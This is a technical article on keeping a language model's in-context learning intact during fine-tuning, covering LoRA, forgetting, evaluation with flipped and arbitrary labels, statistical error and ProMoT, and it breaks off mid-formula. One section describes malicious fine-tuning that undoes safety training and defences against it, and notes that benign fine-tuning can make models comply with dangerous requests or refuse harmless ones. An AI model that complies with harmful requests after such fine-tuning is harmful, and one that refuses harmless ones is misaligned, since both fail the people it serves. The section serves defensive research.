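# Keeping in-context learning intact when a language model is fine-tuned

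## In-context learning and the ways fine-tuning can harm it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples or information in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) documented this ability across dozens of tasks in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Given a few examples, GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic or use an unfamiliar word in a sentence. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, can weaken this ability. The model may improve at that purpose but get worse at learning anything else from a prompt. Researchers have proposed several ways to fine-tune a model without that loss.

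### A prompt with four film reviews

Suppose a user wants to sort film reviews by sentiment and sends a model this text:

```
Review: The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense. Sentiment: Negative
Review: A tender story, beautifully shot. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative
Review: The best cast of any film this year. Sentiment: Positive
Review: I left the cinema grinning. Sentiment:
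```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, an input together with its answer. The fifth line has an input and a blank. The model processes the whole text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt of this kind and determines the answer by comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". A capable model should give "Positive" the higher probability here. If the user's next prompt is about train timetables, the model processes it with the same weights as before, and nothing from the film reviews carries over.

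A model could probably classify the fifth review from its knowledge of English alone. Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" both for learning a new task from demonstrations and for recognising a task from the original training, and they left open which of these a model does. The ambiguity matters in fine-tuning because a model that has stopped using its demonstrations can still classify this review correctly.

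Accuracy also depends on details that should not matter. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, partly because the model favoured labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. A drop in accuracy on one fixed prompt is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has harmed in-context learning.

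A zero-shot test gives the model only an instruction and the input, while a few-shot test adds a few demonstrations. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, but many later experiments use fewer than ten. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% few-shot.

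### Fine-tuning, LoRA and forgetting

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a dataset for one task, the fine-tuned task. For each example, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Brown and colleagues say such a dataset usually contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which take far more work to prepare than four lines in a prompt. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that developers still fine-tune because demonstrations make every prompt longer, and the operator pays for that length with each query. After fine-tuning, the model has the task in its weights and can do it zero-shot.

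Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. It replaces a weight matrix *W*, with *m* rows and *n* columns, with *W* + Δ*W*, and can set each of the *mn* entries of Δ*W* freely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in the paper *LoRA* (2021), freezes *W* and trains small added matrices. In the notation of *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), Δ*W* becomes a product *AB*, where *A* is *m* × *r*, *B* is *r* × *n*, and the rank *r* is far smaller than *m* or *n*. That leaves *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers to train. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the count falls from about 16.8 million to 65,536. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a threefold reduction in memory.

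LoRA can in principle damage in-context learning too, even though it freezes *W*, because the fine-tuned model processes every prompt, including any demonstrations, with *W* + *AB*. Removing *AB* restores the original model.

A model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) lists commonsense reasoning and general knowledge among the abilities at risk. LoRA has a reputation for limiting the loss. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older language model, learned several tasks one after another. It lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks with full fine-tuning, but only 0.6 with LoRA. It also learned less with LoRA, and its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.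 *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six methods that train only a small number of parameters, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the exceptions, a run with an unusually high learning rate (the size of each weight update), LoRA had the most forgetting of the six.

The learning rate may explain a good part of LoRA's advantage. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces the familiar result that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but only when each method runs at the rate that is best for learning the new task. When the experiments also included lower rates and used the same optimizer as in pretraining, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. LoRA is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee a good result if the developer ignores the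 learning rate.

Forgetting also affects some abilities more than others. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the largest losses in instruction-following, mathematics and coding, with drops of roughly 8 to 15 points on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed. Skills that had improved more in post-training (the instruction and preference training that follows pretraining) declined more in fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. In-context learning arises in pretraining, so this pattern suggests it should be fairly safe.

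Experiments that measure in-context learning directly are less reassuring. *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) reports that mT5 lost its few-shot performance on unseen tasks within a thousand steps of training on a single task. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer the humanities questions in MMLU zero-shot. Full fine-tuning raised its zero-shot accuracy but lowered its few-shot accuracy on those questions, so the damage was not limited to unfamiliar subjects.

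*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) reports a milder effect. It measured the in-context gap, which is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with wrongly labelled ones, on a task with arbitrary labels. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was 0.306 before fine-tuning and 0.188 after 5,000 steps of full fine-tuning on a general mix of instructions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the fall is uncertain. After fine-tuning, the model still used its demonstrations, though apparently less than before.

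### Two meanings of "harmful fine-tuning"

The main subject here is fine-tuning that damages in-context learning, whatever the data or intent. Security researchers use "harmful fine-tuning" differently, to mean fine-tuning on data that undoes a model's safety training, so that the model complies with requests it used to refuse (Huang, Hu and colleagues, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, 2024). "Malicious fine-tuning" is a clearer name for the deliberate version. Researchers usually measure its effect by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with.

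An ordinary accuracy test can miss this kind of damage. Huang and colleagues took a copy of Llama-2-7B that had learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on SST-2 film reviews, with varying proportions of harmful examples mixed in. As the proportion rose, the model gave harmful answers much more often, but its accuracy on the film reviews barely changed.

Fine-tuning can damage a model without anyone intending it. A customer may upload harmful text without noticing it, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that purely benign examples can also compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. A model with what they call "safety alignment drift" may comply with dangerous requests or start refusing harmless ones.

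The two kinds of harm overlap when a defence against malicious fine-tuning itself weakens in-context learning. Huang and colleagues give two conditions that such a defence should meet. The model must remain safe after fine-tuning on the customer's data, and it must do about as well on the customer's task as it would have without the defence. A model could meet both conditions and still have lost the ability to follow demonstrations on every other task, because neither condition requires testing that ability.

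### Three situations, and what data the defender has

In the simplest case, a developer fine-tunes a model for one task, such as sorting insurance claims, and has labelled claims and a copy of the original model. The developer wants in-context learning to keep working on other tasks, the protected tasks, but may have no examples of them, since users will think up many of them only after release. The developer must then rely on public datasets and text generated by the original model. This problem arises when a single model has to both sort claims and handle the other tasks users put in prompts. A developer who can keep both models and route each request to the right one avoids it.

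A model's owner may also run extra training as a protective measure and damage in-context learning as a side effect. For example, ICLGuard is a method for switching off in-context learning on one chosen dataset, the blocked dataset. The owner has this dataset and the original model, and wants performance on all other tasks to stay the same, but no one can collect data for all of those tasks.

Some providers, such as OpenAI and Mistral, fine-tune their own models on data that customers upload. The customer controls only what goes into the dataset. The provider can filter the upload and chooses the training algorithm and its settings. Huang and colleagues note that research on defences generally assumes the provider also has two other datasets, one pairing harmful requests with safe answers and one pairing harmful requests with harmful answers. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes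 the same assumption. In both accounts, the provider's harmful examples must differ from those in the customer's upload, because testing a defence would prove nothing if the defender already had the attacker's data.

All of that data concerns safety. Like the developer with the insurance claims, the provider has no examples of the tasks that the customer's users will later describe in their prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that repeating the safety training after every fine-tuning job would take too much computation and might undo some of what the customer paid for, so the fine-tuning run itself is a natural place to intervene.

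### Four families of defence

He and Hu sort the methods for preserving in-context learning into three families: freezing some of the weights, replaying data in the format of in-context learning, and penalising departures from the original model's outputs. Changing the fine-tuning data itself is a fourth. A developer can rewrite the training examples, for instance by adding demonstrations, so that the model still needs its prompt during training. The developer can also limit which weights change, either by freezing some of them or by training through LoRA. Anchoring lets the weights change but adds a penalty when the model departs from the original's outputs, internal activations or weights. The remaining family adds auxiliary data, which is any data included in training to preserve an ability rather than to teach the fine-tuned task.

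Defences against malicious fine-tuning use the same techniques. Nguyen and colleagues review several such methods. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, and also penalises movement of the weights. LDIFS penalises shifts in the model's internal representations. It is therefore hard to tell from a technique's name which ability it will preserve. When a technique adds auxiliary data, much depends on what the added examples contain.

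Replay means training on old, generic or self-generated data alongside the new. Surrogate data stands in for a protected task's own data when the defender cannot get it. For example, if the developer with the insurance claims wants the film-review prompt to keep working but has no film reviews, the developer might mix in few-shot prompts that sort news headlines by topic, hoping that practice with one set of demonstrations keeps the model able to use another. Safety data pairs harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, with refusals. A provider adds it to keep the attack success rate low, but it gives the model no practice in using demonstrations.

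## How to test whether in-context learning has survived

To compare these defences, a developer needs a measurement that falls when a model stops using its demonstrations. Few-shot accuracy is a poor measure because a model can often answer from what it learned in pretraining. Comparing the model's accuracy with correct demonstrations to its accuracy with wrongly labelled ones works better, although the result depends on which wrong labels the developer chooses and on the number of test items.

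### The procedure and the in-context gap

The developer first chooses several protected tasks, or plausible substitutes if the real ones are still unknown. The labelled test items must not appear in the fine-tuning data or any auxiliary data. Each item goes into three prompts: one with correctly labelled demonstrations, one with the same demonstrations but wrong labels, and one with only the instruction and the item. The original model answers all three, and after fine-tuning the new model answers the same prompts. The demonstrations stay in the same order because Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four demonstration reviews could move accuracy by 39 points.

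The in-context gap is

*G* = *A*(correct) − *A*(wrong),

where *A* is accuracy with each set of labels. In both cases an answer counts as right only if it matches the item's true label. The effect of fine-tuning is Δ*G* = *G*(after) − *G*(before), and a clearly negative Δ*G* on a protected task is evidence of damage.

In the film-review prompt, the wrongly labelled version would mark "The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense" as Positive and "A tender story, beautifully shot" as Negative. A model that ignored the labels would classify the last review the same way in both versions, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed the labels completely would always be right when they were correct and always wrong when they were swapped, for a gap of 1.

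The prompt without demonstrations helps explain a change. If accuracy falls by a similar amount on all three prompts, the model has probably lost knowledge of the task itself. If accuracy with correct demonstrations holds steady while the gap shrinks, the model is probably relying more on its weights and less on the labels in the prompt.

### Why few-shot accuracy can mislead

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no demonstrations, with eight correctly labelled ones and with eight whose labels were systematically flipped. These are four of the eight tasks, with accuracies in per cent and the gap in percentage points:

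| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Flipped labels | In-context gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 19.9 |

If fine-tuning left this model unable to use demonstrations but kept its knowledge of film reviews intact, its few-shot accuracy on SST-2 would fall from 92.5% to 90.4%, a drop that a test of a few hundred reviews could easily miss. But the in-context gap would fall from 45.1 points to zero.

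On MRPC, correct demonstrations lowered accuracy, but the model was clearly using their labels, because flipping the labels lowered accuracy by another 19.9 points. On QQP, by contrast, demonstrations nearly doubled accuracy, and most of the improvement remained when the labels were wrong. One explanation, from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), is that demonstrations also show a model which answers are possible, what sort of text to expect and how the prompt is laid out. Across the paper's 12 models, replacing the correct labels with random ones generally lowered performance by 0 to 5 points.

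A healthy model can therefore have a small gap on a familiar task, so a small gap measured only after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model has lost in-context learning. MetaICL, which had extra training on few-shot prompts, lost the least from random labels, at 0.1 to 0.9 points. A defence that uses similar training might shrink the gap on familiar tasks while keeping demonstrations useful, so the developer should report the three accuracies as well as the gap.

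Unreadable answers can distort all of these numbers. On AG News, 12.9% of the model's answers without demonstrations matched none of the labels, and Krishna Kumar excluded them when calculating accuracy. Fine-tuning can easily change how often a model answers in the wrong format, so it is safer to count such answers as errors and report how many there were.

### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

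"Wrong labels" can be random or flipped. With random labels on a two-way task, about half of the demonstrations are still correct, so the contrast with correct labels is weak. Flipping makes every label wrong. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that a model should give the true answer despite random labels, but infer the new relationship from flipped ones.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations for several standard tasks but scored answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below guessing, so it was following the demonstrations. Small models mostly kept giving their usual answers. Another test replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out from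 the demonstrations what each label meant.

The two tests can give conflicting results for the same fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. With arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than its PaLM counterpart. In the flipped-label test, accuracy below chance means that a model is following the flipped labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but worse at overriding the usual meanings of familiar ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, even though the training contained no flipped labels.

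The "semantic override rate" of zero that Krishna Kumar reports for small models under flipped labels would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do. The 47.4% accuracy on SST-2 is more informative because it is close to chance, which means the model was neither following the flipped labels consistently nor ignoring them.

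Arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", are the cleanest way to test whether in-context learning has survived. Without demonstrations the model can only guess which label goes with which class, because pretraining doesn't favor either assignment. A test with flipped labels is also useful if users are likely to redefine familiar words.

### Llama-2-7B before and after 5,000 steps

He and Hu tested Llama-2-7B on 480 episodes. In each, they arbitrarily assigned the labels A and B to two classes and scored only the probabilities of those two labels. The original model's accuracy was 0.669 with correct demonstrations, 0.363 with swapped labels and 0.492 with no demonstrations.

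They then fine-tuned four copies for 5,000 steps on the same general mix of instructions. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. One run froze the attention layers, one froze the MLP layers and one trained everything. The fourth also trained everything, but with an added reward for attention that changes when the demonstrations change. The random-label test gave these results:

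| Model | Correct | Swapped | None | In-context gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.669 | 0.363 | 0.492 | 0.306 (0.231 to 0.379) |
| Attention frozen | 0.663 | 0.360 | 0.492 | 0.302 (0.235 to 0.371) |
| MLP frozen | 0.656 | 0.381 | 0.492 | 0.275 (0.206 to 0.346) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.623 | 0.435 | 0.492 | 0.188 (0.115 to 0.260) |
| Full fine-tuning with attention reward | 0.692 | 0.340 | 0.492 | 0.352 (0.292 to 0.413) |

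The intervals for the original model and ordinary full fine-tuning overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether two estimates differ. The standard errors, calculated from the interval widths, are about 0.038 and 0.037. If the two estimates were independent, the fall of 0.118 would have a standard error of √(0.038² + 0.037²) ≈ 0.053 and a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.22. The fall is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to severe.

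Freezing attention changed the gap by only −0.004 from the original model, leaving it 0.114 above the gap for full fine-tuning. The same arithmetic gives an interval of about −0.10 to +0.10 for the change from the original model, so even this result doesn't rule out a substantial loss. A theoretical analysis by Lee and colleagues favours training only the value matrices inside the attention layers instead.

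The choice of labels affected the gap more than any of the training runs did. When He and Hu tested the original model with X and Y instead of A and B, the gap rose to 0.537. With "foo" and "bar" it was 0.304. Their results after fine-tuning use only A and B. A developer should keep the labels fixed between the two tests and try more than one pair.

### An attention score that training can inflate

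Inspecting a model's attention would take less work than testing its behaviour on hundreds of prompts. He and Hu call one attention-based measure in-context sensitivity. At the last token of a prompt, each attention head gives every token so far a non-negative weight, and these weights add up to 1. Let *p* be the list of weights when the demonstrations are correct, and *q* the list when their labels are mismatched. In-context sensitivity is the distance ‖*p* − *q*‖, averaged over many prompts and over all heads in layers 8 to 16.

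The score has a fixed ceiling:

‖*p* − *q*‖² = ‖*p*‖² + ‖*q*‖² − 2*p*·*q* ≤ 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

Neither squared length can exceed 1, and the product *p*·*q* cannot be negative, so the distance is at most √2, or about 1.414. A head reaches this maximum only if it puts all its weight on a single token in each prompt and that token differs between the two prompts.

These tokens need not be useful. Suppose a head attends only to a comma when the demonstrations are correct and only to a line break when they are wrong. The score is at its maximum, but if neither token carries information about the answer, the change in attention doesn't help the model. He and Hu use this argument to show that, in principle, a model can have the highest possible score and an in-context gap of zero.

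In the run with the attention reward, the score rose from 0.513 at step 100 to 1.413 at step 5,000, while accuracy on 240 MMLU questions fell from 0.371 to 0.279, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The token with the most attention weight was a demonstration's label 58% of the time in the original model, but only 26% of the time by the end of this run. The heads concentrated instead on punctuation, formatting and the text of the demonstrations.

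Some of the reported attention figures are inconsistent. At the end, the largest weight averaged 0.94. Since ‖*p*‖² can never exceed the largest weight in *p*, an average of 0.94 in both prompts would limit the score to about √1.88, or 1.37. A check on layers 12 to 20 gave 1.418, slightly above the theoretical maximum. Rounding might explain the excess over the maximum, but the conflict with the 0.94 average suggests that the figures describe different sets of heads or prompts. The exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding that attention became much sharper and moved away from the labels.

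An earlier version of this run used the same prompts for the attention reward and the evaluation. He and Hu noticed the mistake at step 1,960 and started again with separate sets of prompts. Anyone who trains on few-shot prompts to preserve in-context learning could make the same mistake.

### Two behavioural tests that disagree

He and Hu conclude that the attention score reached its ceiling while in-context learning stayed near zero. Their claim about in-context learning depends on a harder test with multiple-choice questions. The gap on this test was −0.010 with the attention reward, but it was also close to zero in the other runs: 0.025 with attention frozen, 0.005 with the MLP layers frozen and 0.035 with ordinary full fine-tuning. They give no figure for the original model.

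Without the original model's score, the test cannot show whether any of the runs lost or preserved in-context learning, because the original model might have scored near zero too. Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered scores on multiple-choice tasks by an average of only 1.7 points in models that benefited from demonstrations.

The random-label test does respond to demonstrations, and the run with the attention reward had the largest gap on it, 0.164 larger than with ordinary full fine-tuning (approximate interval 0.07 to 0.26). He and Hu acknowledge this result and argue that it rules out a general insensitivity in their behavioural tests. They are right, but the question-answering test alone could still be insensitive. Their data are compatible with the attention reward having protected the learning of arbitrary labels while damaging performance on MMLU.

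The fall in MMLU accuracy from 0.371 to 0.279 also comes from a single run. When He and Hu repeated a different fine-tuning method with three random seeds, accuracy was 0.313, 0.367 and 0.429, a range wider than the fall. Even so, two results suggest that the fall was real. Accuracy in the single run stayed between 0.254 and 0.283 at every reported checkpoint from step 2,500 onwards, and a related run with a modified attention reward finished at 0.283.

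He and Hu still recommend attention scores for monitoring models that have not been trained on those scores, but their own runs give this advice little support. The score was 0.516 in the original model, 0.500 after ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.492 after fine-tuning with attention frozen. The fully fine-tuned model's score stayed closer to the original, yet that model lost far more of the gap on the random-label test.

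### The anchored runs

To avoid the problem, He and Hu also tried a modified reward that counted attention changes more heavily when correct demonstrations raised the probability of the right answer. It barely helped, with an attention score of 1.397.

Three other runs penalised changes from the original model. AnchorTune, the paper's own method, penalised changes in the attention weights on a fixed set of few-shot prompts, and made each training step about 25% slower. The second run penalised changes in the output probabilities, and the third penalised changes in the model's weights. With the same seed, the three runs reached 0.367, 0.383 and 0.363 on MMLU, and their attention scores stayed close to 0.5.

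He and Hu conclude that anchoring is safer than maximising attention, but their experiments don't show whether it preserved in-context learning. Ordinary full fine-tuning without an anchor scored 0.375 on MMLU with an attention score of 0.500, so on these measures there was no damage for anchoring to repair. The damage appeared in the random-label test, and the study reports no random-label results for the anchored runs. On the question-answering test, the gaps were near zero in all runs, with or without anchoring.

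### Different ways of using a prompt

Even a reliable test covers only some of the ways a model uses its prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which copying the nearest example gives a different answer from applying the stated rules. A prompt might define the ending "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", then show that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". Asked for "big many wug", a model that applies the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one.

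Fine-tuning can improve one of these skills without changing another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on exercises that define a term and then ask a question about it. Its accuracy with made-up labels on TREC, a question-classification dataset, was 17.6 points higher than after training on the original documents, but its preference for copying in the word-ending test did not change.

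Test results also depend on how similar the demonstrations are to the test items. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on prompts that contained demonstrations. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from closely related ones. Training with similar demonstrations made models more likely to copy labels and less accurate when no close match was available. A developer who tests only one kind of demonstration could miss either weakness.

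### Sampling error

During training, He and Hu measured the question-answering gap on 200 items, with accuracy around 30%. The standard error of one such accuracy is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 points. For a difference between two accuracies from independent sets of items, the variances add:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.046.

The standard error is 4.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points either side of the estimate. The highest gap in the run with the attention reward was 5 points, at step 1,500, which is well within that margin.

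Using the same items in both conditions usually reduces the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference for each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. Here the difference is +1 if the model is right only with correct demonstrations, −1 if it is right only with wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. If the difference is +1 for 10 of the 200 items and −1 for another 10, the standard error is √(20/200) / √200, or about 2.2 points.

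The change in the gap is noisier because it combines four accuracies. With independent samples of 200 items at 30% accuracy, its standard error would be 6.5 points. The developer can again reduce this error by pairing, which here means subtracting each item's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards and averaging the differences.

Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ, the number of items is

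*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²,

where *v* is the variance of the individual differences. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,300 items if the samples are independent and accuracy is 30%. With paired items that disagree as rarely as in the example above, it takes about 310.

These formulas assume a reasonably large test. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated smaller tests and found that, with 100 items, standard 95% intervals for accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, the standard interval has zero width. For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which common software can calculate.

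Some noise comes from random variation in the model's answers rather than from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two models needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well brings it to between 2 and 4. In a classification test, the developer can avoid this variation by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels.

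Adding test items doesn't help if they all share the same four demonstrations, since the result may hold only for that set. The developer should draw several sets of demonstrations and average each item's results across them before calculating the standard error, because repeated answers to one item are not independent. The developer should also repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.

Finally, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that in-context learning has survived, because the test may have been too small to detect a loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by fixing equivalence bounds in advance and comparing two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ when nothing has changed. If a developer decides beforehand that a loss of 5 points is tolerable, in-context learning passes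 only if the whole confidence interval for Δ*G* lies above −0.05. The run with frozen attention would fail on the rough interval calculated earlier, even though it lost almost nothing on average.

### A short checklist

- Choose protected tasks that use the prompt in different ways, including at least one with arbitrary labels, and keep the test items out of all training data.
- Before fine-tuning, fix the prompts, the labels and the largest acceptable loss.
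- Test the original and fine-tuned models on the same items with correct, wrongly labelled and no demonstrations.
- Report all three accuracies, the number of unreadable answers, and the change in the in-context gap with a paired confidence interval.
- Repeat the test with several sets of demonstrations, and the fine-tuning with several seeds.
- Conclude that in-context learning has survived only if the interval excludes an unacceptable loss.

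## Changing the fine-tuning data so that the model keeps using its prompt

If these tests show a loss, the developer can look for the cause in the training data before changing the training method. Suppose every example for the insurance model pairs a claim with "Approve" or "Reject". The model can do well on this data without using any other instruction, document or demonstration that a prompt might contain. Researchers have traced losses to answers that all have the same format, to questions the model can answer without the supplied text, and to heavy repetition of the same facts. Adding demonstrations to the training examples can fail to fix the loss, and sometimes makes it worse.

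### A single answer format

In the clearest case, from 2022, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on a dataset called RTE. Each RTE example contains two sentences, and the model answers "True" if one follows from the other and "False" if it doesn't. During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, with one demonstration each. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to these questions were "True" or "False". For English-to-German translation, the share passed 99% after 500 steps.

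They call this format specialisation. "Format" covers whatever the training answers have in common, such as their length, language, punctuation and range of possible values.

They shuffled the RTE answers to check whether the model learns the format before the task. The shuffled answers were still all "True" or "False", but they no longer depended on the sentences. They compared the gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights, for the real and the shuffled data. At the start of training the cosine similarity was close to 1, so the weights moved in almost the same direction whether or not the answers matched the sentences. By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and the model was answering nearly all the trivia questions with "True" or "False".

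Their remedy, ProMoT, lets a small removable component learn the format first:

1. Place a "soft prompt" before each input. This is a short series of trainable vectors, each the same size as the vectors that represent ordinary tokens, and it need not correspond to any readable text.
2. Freeze the model and train only the soft prompt on RTE. Because the format is the quickest thing to learn, the soft prompt should absorb it.
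3. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model's weights. The model now answers "True" or "False" already, so the remaining errors mostly concern which of the two is right.
4. After training, keep the soft prompt for RTE and remove it for tasks with other formats.

The table shows some of the results. RTE scores are zero-shot, except in the last column, where one demonstration also preceded each training example. The other tests used four demonstrations. The translation and summary scores measure overlap with a reference text.

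| Test | Original | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT | ProMoT with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (fine-tuned task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| English to German | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Another entailment task (CB) | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 82.1 |
| Average of eight unseen tasks | 18.8 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 |

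Standard fine-tuning reduced six of the eight task scores to almost zero, but the average fell by only 2.2 points because the score on CB, which closely resembles RTE, rose sharply. CB also accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points that ProMoT gained over the original model. ProMoT kept the model's trivia score and improved its summaries, but the German translation score fell by more than half.

Training in two stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the weights together, accuracy on one-shot trivia was 0.75%, compared with 17.6% for the original model. Accuracy was 0.83% with a fixed, random soft prompt, and 0.03% with no soft prompt but an ordinary demonstration before every RTE example. Those demonstrations also ended in "True" or "False", so the model got no practice with any other kind of answer.

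The soft prompt may have absorbed more than the format. It reached 91.3% on RTE by itself, and the second stage added only 1.4 points. The weights may have kept their old abilities partly because they had so little left to learn. The second stage had more to learn when the fine-tuned task was English-to-French translation, and ProMoT then lowered four-shot trivia accuracy from 19.0% to 15.2%. Standard fine-tuning lowered it to about 3%.

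A simpler fix is to train on a second task with a different format. After standard fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation, the model scored 15.8% on one-shot trivia, close to the original 17.6%. But it scored only 0.9 on German translation, compared with 4.0 for the original model and 18.8 for a model fine-tuned with ProMoT on the same mixture. Perhaps it had learned to answer translation prompts in French. For the insurance model, adding a little training data with free-text answers might therefore protect some tasks but not others.

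ProMoT is now mainly of historical interest. mT5 was a weak few-shot learner to begin with, and the experiments did not include wrongly labelled demonstrations. A trivia demonstration mostly shows what kind of answer to give, since the model has to recall the answer to the next question from its weights. The results therefore show that ProMoT preserved the model's ability to switch formats, but they are much weaker evidence about its ability to learn from labels. Later work, some of it by the same first author, found that models can neglect their prompts even after training on varied conversations, where no single answer format dominates.

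### Questions the model can answer without the context

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared eight open-source models before and after instruction tuning in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text, asked a question about that sentence, and counted how many of the expected keywords appeared in the answer. Most of the models had a higher error rate after instruction tuning.

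Much of the loss depended on the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's. Without the template, the tuned models made fewer errors, and some did better than the original pretrained model. Llama-2-13B-Chat found 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The model could evidently still retrieve the sentence, but was less likely to when the template was present. A developer who sees a loss after fine-tuning should retest without the template before concluding that the ability is gone.

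With the template, the models also put less attention on the user's text and more on the assistant's. Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to correct this by scaling down the attention that certain heads gave to everything except the user's text. The 13-billion-parameter model's keyword recall rose to 93.8%. But its score on DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts in a passage, fell from 46.2 to 45.8, so the shift in attention explains only part of the problem.

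A fine-tuned model's bias toward its memory over its prompt may come from training examples that it can answer from memory. Suppose a user pastes in an article about France and asks for the name of its capital. Training rewards the answer "Paris" whether or not the model used the article. After many such examples, the model may learn to give the user's text less weight.

To find the examples that do depend on the context, they use an instruction-tuned model to score each response:

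*s* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max<sub>*h*</sub> *a*<sub>*h*</sub>(*t*).

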